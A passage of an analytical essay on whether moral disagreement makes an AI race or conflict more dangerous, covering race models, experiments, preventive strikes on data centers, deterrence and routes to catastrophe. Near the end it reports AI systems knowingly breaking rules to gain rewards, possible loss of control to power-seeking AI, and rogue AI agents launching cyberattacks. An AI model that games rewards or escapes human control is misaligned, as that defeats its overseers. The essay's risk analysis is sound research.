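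The Cold War gives some support to both views. Each superpower claimed that its system was right for all humanity, but they avoided open war with each other for over forty years, presumably because each stood to lose more from a nuclear war than it could gain. Yet they armed and financed opposing forces in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and elsewhere, in wars that killed millions. Haas also points out that American hostility faded in the late 1980s as Mikhail Gorbachev moved away from Soviet ideology, while the Soviet Union still had its full nuclear arsenal.

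So the record doesn't show that opposed values are usually enough to start a war between states, or even that they are necessary. But opposed values do seem to affect how leaders interpret a rival's power. In the earlier invented case, the religious government would have some reason to fear any neighbor about to finish a superintelligent AI, and more reason if that neighbor had said it planned to close religious courts everywhere. Nobody has reliably measured how often this extra fear makes the difference between peace and war.

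### Are moral conflicts harder to end?

The evidence is somewhat better here. Svensson (2007), in *Fighting with Faith*, examined every government-rebel pair in civil wars between 1989 and 2003. Wars were less likely to end in a negotiated settlement if either side had made explicit religious demands, but whether the two sides belonged to different religions made no difference. This matters for AI because a quarrel about whose rules everyone must follow is about demands. Two states with very different cultures that don't try to govern each other's people would be more like the wars in which the sides differed only in religious identity.

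Studies disagree about whether religious differences make conflicts harder to settle. Russell Leng and Patrick Regan compared more than 700 mediation attempts from 1945 to 1995 and found that differences in religious identity hindered mediation, according to E-International Relations. Deitch (2022), in *Is Religion a Barrier to Peace?*, looked at 118 domestic conflicts between 1990 and 2014. The religious ones tended to last longer, but religion had no strong effect on how they ended, how violent they were or whether they started again.

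Both secular and religious beliefs can prolong wars. *Rebels with a Cause* (Basedau, Deitch and Zellman, 2022) found that secular ideologies tended to lengthen civil wars during the Cold War and that religious ones have become more important since. *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2025) found that wars with revolutionary socialist rebels were longer and killed more people in battle than other civil wars, though the rebels won no more often. Yet *Did Marxism Make a Difference?* found that Marxist civil wars were also more likely to end in a negotiated compromise. One possible reason is that disciplined organizations are better able to make their fighters obey an agreement.

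These correlations may exaggerate the effect of beliefs. Isaacs found that organizations become more likely to use religious rhetoric as a conflict grows longer and more intense, so long wars may produce religious demands as well as result from them. Svensson and Nilsson reduce this problem in later data by classifying each side according to the first aims it stated publicly. Selection bias is harder to address, because studies of how wars end include only disputes that became wars and leave out any religious disputes that governments settled through talks. Religious rebels may also differ from others in ways unrelated to faith, such as having foreign backers who want them to keep fighting.

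Another article in E-International Relations suggests that secular governments may be just as unwilling to settle as religious rebels, because they assume that religion makes people violent and irrational. If so, the belief that a rival is a fanatic could block a deal that the rival would accept.

Yet people have settled even bitter religious wars. France had eight civil wars between Catholics and Protestants from 1562 to 1598. They ended with the Edict of Nantes, which let Protestants worship in certain places and keep fortified towns. In Germany, the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, after millions had died. The settlement fixed the public religion of most territories as it had been in 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer force his subjects to follow. On religious questions, Catholics and Protestants in the imperial assembly met separately and had to agree,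 so neither could outvote the other. More recently, governments in the Philippines and Tajikistan have reached comprehensive peace agreements with Islamist movements, as Nilsson and Svensson note.

The Catholics and Protestants made peace without agreeing about God, because neither could defeat the other without unacceptable losses. The French settlement lasted only while that was true. The crown took the Protestants' fortified towns in 1629, and Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685. The same commitment problem would arise with a government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage, since it would have as little need to keep such a bargain.

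The difficulty of ending moral conflicts could also help start a war over AI, because talks would have a deadline. Catholics and Protestants in France had 36 years to reach terms, but the two governments in the invented case have about one year. If opposed values make their talks last longer than that, the government that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can. This assumes that what prolongs a war also delays a deal in peacetime, which we can't learn from studies of civil wars. The experiment in Iran gives some support for this assumption, since the country was not at war when people who held nuclear energy sacred turned against a deal because it came with 40 billion dollars.

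## Does disagreement about values make a race to build AI more dangerous?

Formal models suggest that disagreement about values makes a race to build AI more dangerous. In these models, the worse each side thinks a rival's success would be, the fewer precautions it takes, and the more likely a disaster becomes. It is less clear how much of the hostility between rivals comes from values, because rivals with identical morals can also race for profit, status or protection from each other. The models cover accidents with the AI itself but leave out the possibility that a race ends in war.

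### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

Armstrong and colleagues imagine *n* teams competing to build the first advanced AI.

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

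The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to skimping on precautions. If μ is 0.5, even the least capable team can beat the most capable one if it takes no precautions and the other takes them all.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity is therefore how bad the team considers losing to the rival, as a fraction of how bad it considers a disaster. At an enmity of 0.1, losing is a tenth as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it is just as bad.

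In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and one of them considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/*n*.

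The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, they take every precaution.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, safety is 0.25/*e*. The risk of disaster is 75 percent when enmity (*e*) is 1, 50 percent when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.25. In this example, a race is very dangerous even at moderate levels of hostility and carries no risk at mild ones.

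Both teams would be better off if both took more care. At an enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff from the race is 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution. But if only one team took every precaution, it would be sure to lose, and the winner would still be careless.

At an enmity of 0.5, adding a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent. This suggests that moral distrust may have made AI more dangerous by helping to create OpenAI and Anthropic, unless the new companies also led others to take more care. Extra teams can instead lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

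Hostility also does no harm if skimping on safety can't change who wins. If μ were 2, two teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would take every precaution at any level of enmity up to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. The same formula would give a risk of 83 percent at an enmity of 1.5. But such a team would also want to sabotage its rival's safety work, even if everyone suffered, and the model can't represent that motive.

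### What the teams know about each other

The risk also depends on what the teams know. This table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams and μ = 0.5.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

When everyone knows both capabilities, the risk depends on the leader's margin, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's safety, *s*. It would then get *s* − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a margin of 0.1, the leader's AI works 10 percent of the time at an enmity of 1,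 20 percent at 0.5, and always at 0.1.

When each team knows only its own capability, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.25 lowers the risk by just ten percentage points. Even with enmity close to zero, the formula gives a risk of about 67 percent. The risk stays high because weaker teams take fewer precautions in this version, so a team that becomes more careful may let a more reckless one win. Each team has reason to fear the other's carelessness even if it doesn't object to the other's goals.

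That result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with a chance of winning that grows with a team's lead. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. With their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 5, and 99 percent if it is 50. When luck affects the outcome in their model, states that care little about who wins take every precaution, even if they keep their capabilities secret.

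In this model, higher enmity never makes states more careful, whatever they know, and it does more harm when the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as researchers learn what it takes to finish. If they are right, the same disagreement about values could be fairly harmless early in AI research and dangerous near the end.

Openness about capabilities makes an indecisive race safer, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners on safety. But in a very decisive race between hostile states, openness can increase the danger, because two states that learn they are level have a strong reason to cut corners.

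The loser's AI might also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this possibility makes states less careful, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the risk in the simplest example rises under their formula from zero to 12.5 percent when enmity is 0.25, and from 50 to 62.5 percent when it is 0.5.

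How hostile the two sides are also affects whether it is dangerous for a laggard to catch up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard in a moderately hostile race doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. If the two sides are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will risk using an unsafe version while still behind, so catching up lowers the risk to both sides. Giving the weaker side better technology could therefore make a very hostile race safer but a moderately hostile one more dangerous.

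They also warn that better safety methods may achieve less than expected, because states that had avoided the riskiest technologies may start to use them once the technologies become somewhat safer. This wider use can cancel the improvement or even raise the total risk.

### Did the builders of the atomic bomb care who won?

The race for the atomic bomb offers some evidence that enmity reduces caution. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until the first test in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the US government accepted such risks partly because it feared a German bomb, and would presumably have accepted less risk if its only competitor had been Britain. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would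 have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, and the Manhattan Project went ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project continued to take unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was clear. Fear of the Nazis may have started the race, but it can't be all that kept it going. The United States was still at war with Japan, officials were thinking about the Soviet Union, and thousands of people had spent years trying to make the bomb work.

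### What people do in an artificial race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of strangers played companies racing to develop a technology. Each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

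A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round risked losing everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, at a maximum of 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and players who had accepted more risk in an earlier gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 percent condition, which the researchers added after seeing the first results.

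The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 340 people who finished, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In the simpler versions of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because earlier Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

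Fernández Domingos and Han didn't vary enmity between players, so their experiment provides little evidence about its effect. The players had no known moral disagreement, yet they chose Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds, so people will skimp on safety to beat a stranger whose values they know nothing about. However, a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt the loser.

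The rules gave players a strong reason to choose Unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect 99 points.

In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the same game. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most models also kept to a few patterns of play, while people used many.

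These differences may not reflect strategy. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Telling a model that it was playing a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one also raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An AI's advice to a government on how fast to go might therefore mostly reflect the attitude its users had given it.

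Pham and colleagues also reconstructed Fernández Domingos and Han's model of how strategies spread when players imitate successful ones. With the model's standard settings, Unsafe choices fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. The human players' choices didn't change at all, although a version of the model with much more random behavior fits them better. This mismatch is a reason to distrust the exact percentages in other race models too, including the sharp fall from 50 percent to zero in Armstrong and colleagues' simplest model.

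### Does safety really slow a team down?

All these models assume that precautions slow development. Some clearly do, such as testing a model for months before release, or giving safety research computing power that could have been used to train a better model. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but reportedly never delivered it. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

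Other safety work helps a team win the race, because an AI that ignores its instructions makes a poor product and an even worse weapon. Even a reckless company therefore has to solve part of the alignment problem. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study, so a slower race could delay their work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls this one of the better arguments for racing but rejects the conclusion.

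Safety and speed probably conflict most over dangers that don't show up in ordinary use. A company will quickly fix a model that gives customers wrong answers, but it has much less commercial reason to spend a year checking whether a model would behave differently if it could seize power. A hated rival close behind makes that delay look riskier.

### Would a rival's success be as bad as a disaster?

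Some people in the American debate talk as if enmity were close to 1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecasts have reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race with China. Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning that there would be no day after tomorrow is similar.

If "disaster" means that everyone dies, few people would consider a rival's success nearly as bad. Most citizens of a defeated country would still have families, friends and some pleasures. Their leaders might lose their power, their freedom or their lives, so enmity may be much higher among the people who decide how fast to race than among those they represent.

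But a leader may imagine a smaller disaster. Suppose a president thinks a careless AI project might cause an accident that does 20 units of harm, and that permanent Chinese dominance would do 60. Enmity is then 3, far beyond the range that Armstrong and colleagues studied. A president who hates China no more than other people do could reach this figure just by doubting that AI could kill everyone. Someone with the same opinion of China who thought an AI disaster would do 600 units of harm would have an enmity of 0.1. Persuading leaders that the technology is dangerous may therefore lower enmity more than persuading them that their rivals are decent.

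Values could also affect the race by shaping how much each side cares about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more about this than autocracies. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it has to respond to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

### Would shared values stop the race?

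Enmity covers everything that makes losing worse than winning, not only dislike of the rival's values. Emery-Xu and colleagues name two sources of it, an existing rivalry and the size of the advantage the technology gives. The second can apply even to states with the same values.

Companies in the same country already compete hard, even though their values often differ little. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and no firm needs to object to what another would do with its AI. Once the market for AGI is large enough, the firms race to build it even though each can expect to lose from achieving it. Splitting the same resources among more firms also makes them put more into speed and less into safety.

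Status works in a similar way, because only one team can be first. The United States spent more than 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA in the mid-1960s, largely to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Hostility between the two political systems made that race matter more, but two friendly scientists may also rush to be first to publish the same discovery.

In the simplest model, how much resolving a moral disagreement would reduce the risk depends on how much enmity comes from other sources. Suppose enmity between two teams is 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from values and 0.3 from money and fear. Resolving their moral disagreement would reduce the risk from 50 to 17 percent. If enmity were 1 and values again accounted for 0.2, the risk would fall only from 75 to 69 percent.

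The same moral disagreement adds more danger between teams with little other reason for hostility, such as two laboratories in California, than between states that already fear each other's armies.

### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger won't stop a race by itself if the disaster would hit both sides equally. Suppose two states can each deploy an AI worth 100 at a cost of 10. The AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in which each state would lose 500, and a state that deploys second gets nothing from its AI.

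- Deploying first is worth 50 − 250 − 10, or −210.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −250.

Each state prefers to go first, although it expects a terrible loss. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000, going first would be worth −460 and not going first −500, so going first would still be better by 40. The loss from the disaster cancels out because it counts equally against both choices. With these numbers, a state deploys first whenever the AI is worth more than 20, although it expects a net gain only above 520. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

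Distrust of a rival's competence makes this worse. If each state believes its own AI has a 60 percent chance of working and its rival's has 50 percent, the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 100. Tan calls the part of this advantage that comes from distrust the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AI may have the strongest reason to build it first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. The reasoning doesn't require moral disagreement, since two laboratories could both want to save humanity and each think the other too careless to be trusted with the attempt.

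Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get zero, far better than −210. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore starts with the choice between building and pausing. If its rival pauses, a state gains by building only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a disaster would be, both compared with a joint pause. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If the chance of disaster is higher than that, neither state has any reason to break a joint pause that it trusts the other to keep.

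Enmity doesn't appear in that formula. A state won't start building if it is sure its rival has stopped and it thinks the danger is above the threshold, however much it fears the rival's success. This seems to contradict the idea that hostile values drive the race.

But the greater the enmity, the more confident a state must be that its rival will pause for pausing to make sense. Suppose a joint pause is worth 0, winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9, and any AI has a 20 percent chance of causing one. A state with an enmity of 0.1 should pause if it thinks there is at least a 29 percent chance that its rival will too. With an enmity of 0.9, the threshold rises to 78 percent. In this example, states with hostile values can still pause, but they need much better evidence that the other side is keeping its word.

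Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against the interest of every state, including the likely winner. They say supporters of racing assume four things: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, a state's security depends on who gets that advantage, and other states are racing or will race. Even if all four are true, the winner could still lose control of its AI, provoke a war, or see its own society break down because changes come too fast. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one doesn't justify rejecting the others. For example, if there were five independent dangers, each with a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 percent.

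They concede that racing may make sense for a state whose opponent is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a state can influence its opponent through cooperation or deterrence. They also doubt that a race to AGI had begun when they wrote in 2025. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the race as inevitable, but it is less helpful to a government that has already seen its rival cut safety tests, because that government can no longer prevent a race by holding back.

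The argument is also about self-interest, and some groups want more than security. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that winning could mean controlling all the resources in the reachable universe, which might outweigh the harm of a disaster on Earth. If winning is nine times as good as a disaster is bad, the threshold rises from 10 to 90 percent. Such a group might break a joint pause even if it had no hostility toward its rival and thought its own AI would probably fail.

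## How could a conflict over AI become a global catastrophe?

A conflict over AI could become a global catastrophe in at least four ways. An attack on a rival's AI project could escalate into nuclear war. Rivals rushing to build advanced AI could lose control of it. The winning side could kill or permanently repress people who reject its values. Hostile states could also fail to cooperate against another danger, such as an engineered pandemic. Each of these would require several things to go wrong in sequence, and disagreement about values matters more in some than in others.

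Many of these dangers would exist even between rivals who agreed about morality. Two liberal governments might fear each other's armies even though they would run the world under nearly the same laws. If a danger is just as great between them as between the religious and the liberal government, it comes from rivalry for power, and settling moral disputes would not reduce it.

### An attack on an AI project that becomes a nuclear war

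This route has five steps:

1. A government concludes that its rival will soon have an AI that gives it a decisive advantage.
2. It attacks the rival's AI project.
3. The victim retaliates, and both sides escalate.
4. They use nuclear weapons against each other's cities.
5. Smoke from the burning cities blocks sunlight, and harvests fail around the world.

Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, lists many possible targets, including data centers, chip factories, power stations, AI models and the people who build them. The methods of attack range from missile strikes and assassinations to sabotage that the victim might mistake for an accident.

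Armed forces have already attacked data centers. Iranian drones struck two Amazon centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). But these were commercial cloud centers, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building advanced AI.

American analysts now discuss attacks of that kind openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US officials rehearse deciding when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented this as a call to prepare for attacks on Chinese data centers. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS paper, includes such strikes among the options but calls them the most dangerous and the most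 likely to lead to war, according to the French-language article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

#### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from trying to reach superintelligence alone. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state can expect its rivals to disable any such project, so it has little reason to start one. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centers.

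The rivals would have two reasons to act against the project. If it succeeded, its owner might dominate them, and if the owner lost control of the AI, they might die along with everyone else. The first reason is stronger when the rivals abhor the owner's values, but the second would be just as strong between two liberal governments.

MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before the event it fears, relying on what its spies can learn about code and experiments. The two sides may also disagree about which project has gone too far. IAPS expects China's spying to be effective, which could make China's beliefs about the danger roughly accurate. That would prevent some false alarms, but it would also let China notice a real threat.

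Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI program. MAIM works only while AI projects are easy to damage, but RAND researchers recommend dispersing and hardening data centers so that states are less tempted to attack them. A government that follows this advice is safer from attack, but its rivals also have a harder time restraining it.

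The state leading the AI race may not be able to deter an attack on its AI projects by threatening to retaliate in kind. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who trades a rook for a queen, since the state would sacrifice its own weaker AI project to destroy a stronger one. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the rival's AI industry, which increases the risk of escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* opposes having great powers enforce controls on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead.

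#### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, possibly because a state that already has AGI can use it to make an attack cheaper or more effective. The more dangerous time may therefore be after one state has developed AGI, when its rival is about to catch up.

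They identify four things that affect the risk, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version of the paper:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift
- how well an attack would work
- how much it would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, including the chance that it will make excessive demands once it is stronger

Values mainly affect the last of these. The religious government expects a victorious rival to abolish its courts and rewrite its laws, and it would certainly consider that excessive. In the second pair, the weaker government might expect to lose territory or trade, but not its whole way of life. It would still have some reason to attack, because its leaders could lose power and a friendly neighbor might elect an unfriendly government.

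The second step, the decision to attack, is the least plausible. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either China or the United States would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless from outside. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might do so again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

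The third step is also far from certain. Mueller is confident that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though nobody can know in advance where the limit is. A state could slow a rival for months with a corrupted software update without coming close to war.

#### Would nuclear weapons still protect a state from superintelligence?

If nuclear weapons would still deter the owner of a superintelligence, the attacker's main reason for acting is mistaken. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could help its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. The only other way he sees to overcome nuclear deterrence is to stop nearly every weapon the enemy launches, which he thinks would be even harder.

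Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't guarantee an attacker's safety, because bombs can arrive by other means. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Fearon concludes that only something like mind control on a vast scale could guarantee that an attacker would be safe.

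If Fearon is right, and both governments in the hypothetical case have nuclear weapons, the liberal one could become a hundred times richer and still be unable to force its rival to close a single religious court, so neither would need to start a war to protect its way of life.

This is the best reason to expect restraint, but it has limits. Fearon accepts that states might respond to better AI with dangerous countermeasures. Hiding bombs in foreign cities would be one example. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons to protect them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to launch in a crisis.

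#### War without a decision to attack

A race could also cause an accidental nuclear war. Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, describes a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI might locate an enemy's submarines or disable its command systems, making nuclear states feel they must launch sooner. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which language models showed worrying tendencies toward nuclear escalation.

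Rendall and colleagues think some nuclear states might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of that decision, is a precedent, and automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Shared values would probably do less to prevent an accidental war than to prevent a deliberate attack, since a false alarm can start a flash war between any two states with automated weapons aimed at each other.

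#### How many people would die?

Most deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia et al., 2022) modeled crops, fisheries and livestock after wars of different sizes. The table gives three of its cases.

| War | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
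| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and allies, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

None of the cases is a war between only the United States and China. China has roughly 600 warheads, so the middle row may be the closest, but the result would depend heavily on how many weapons each side fired and whether they hit cities.

The hunger figures assume that countries stop trading food, and farmers and governments might adapt better than the model assumes. The amount of smoke is the most disputed part. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) emphasized the uncertainty about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Without famine, all three wars would still pass the threshold of 10 million deaths, but none would kill a tenth of humanity.

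### Losing control of an AI during a race

On the second route, the two sides race rather than attack each other. Each cuts testing to save time, and one deploys an AI with goals nobody intended. The AI gains enough power that people can no longer stop it, and it kills or disempowers them. The models of corner-cutting discussed earlier cover the first half of this chain.

Rendall and colleagues consider losing control of an AI the worst of three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China. The other two are that the United States could lose and that the race could start a war. They reason that even a defeated country can recover, but humanity may not recover from an AI that escapes its control.

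Racing also makes safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. And a test that shows a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can then stop. A company that finds a serious flaw in its model a month before a rival's launch may release the model anyway.

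Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang connect this danger to ideology through the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control because they find falling behind a rival unacceptable. The religious and liberal governments are more likely to think this way than two governments that could tolerate each other's rule.

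The weakest step in this argument is the last, from a poorly tested AI to one that people cannot stop. Many careless releases would do only limited damage. Rendall and colleagues give some evidence that the underlying problem is real. They say AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards they learned to seek in training, and they cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. But breaking a rule to get a higher score is far from taking over the world. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either way about whether power-seeking AI was a large existential risk.

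#### Is China racing?

This chain of events also requires two countries to be racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt, based on China's public behavior, that China is racing yet. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They cite ÓhÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence, some sincerely and others perhaps for profit.

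According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the main goal of Chinese AI researchers in the way it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. A government would have good reason to hide an AGI program, so its public behavior is limited evidence about one.

Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could start one by persuading China that it has to compete. Moral hostility could contribute, since an official who already considers the rival country evil needs less proof that it is racing. But commercial competition could also start a race between the United States and its closest allies, and an AI out of control would be just as dangerous even if its makers agreed about ethics.

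States with opposed values can still cooperate on safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that states have the same reason to share methods for aligning AI.

#### A rogue AI could also start a war

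The first two routes can combine. In one exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advised a simulated US president on how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most pressing needs was to establish who was responsible. A government that expected the worst of a rival might blame that rival for an attack that no government had ordered, and retaliate before investigators could correct the mistake.

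### A winner who kills or represses everyone else

In the third route, one side gets an AI that does what that side wants, gains a decisive advantage, and uses it to force its values on the rest of the world. The winner kills or permanently represses people who refuse to comply, and no one else is strong enough to intervene.

Killing on that scale would be a global catastrophe, and so would worldwide imprisonment or torture. Laws that the losing side finds abhorrent would not count as one by themselves.

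People with extreme power have sometimes killed for the sake of a moral vision. From 1975 to 1979, the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million Cambodians, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population, while trying to create a purely agrarian communist society. Vietnam ended their rule by invading, but no outside power could do the same to a regime with a decisive advantage over other countries.

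Other winners have been far more restrained. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, although many Americans hated communism. After World War II, the Allies replaced the political systems of West Germany and Japan without trying to exterminate people who disliked the new ones. These cases are only partly reassuring, because the early American arsenal was too small to give the United States control of the world. A winner with superintelligence might also need people's labor and goodwill much less than any past occupier did.

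The weakest step in the argument is the claim that AI could give one side a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this may take a very large lead. In their example, a state with AI at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one just behind it. Keeping such a lead would be hard because a rival could steal the model. AI companies generally rank at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level 5 would stop the best-equipped states.

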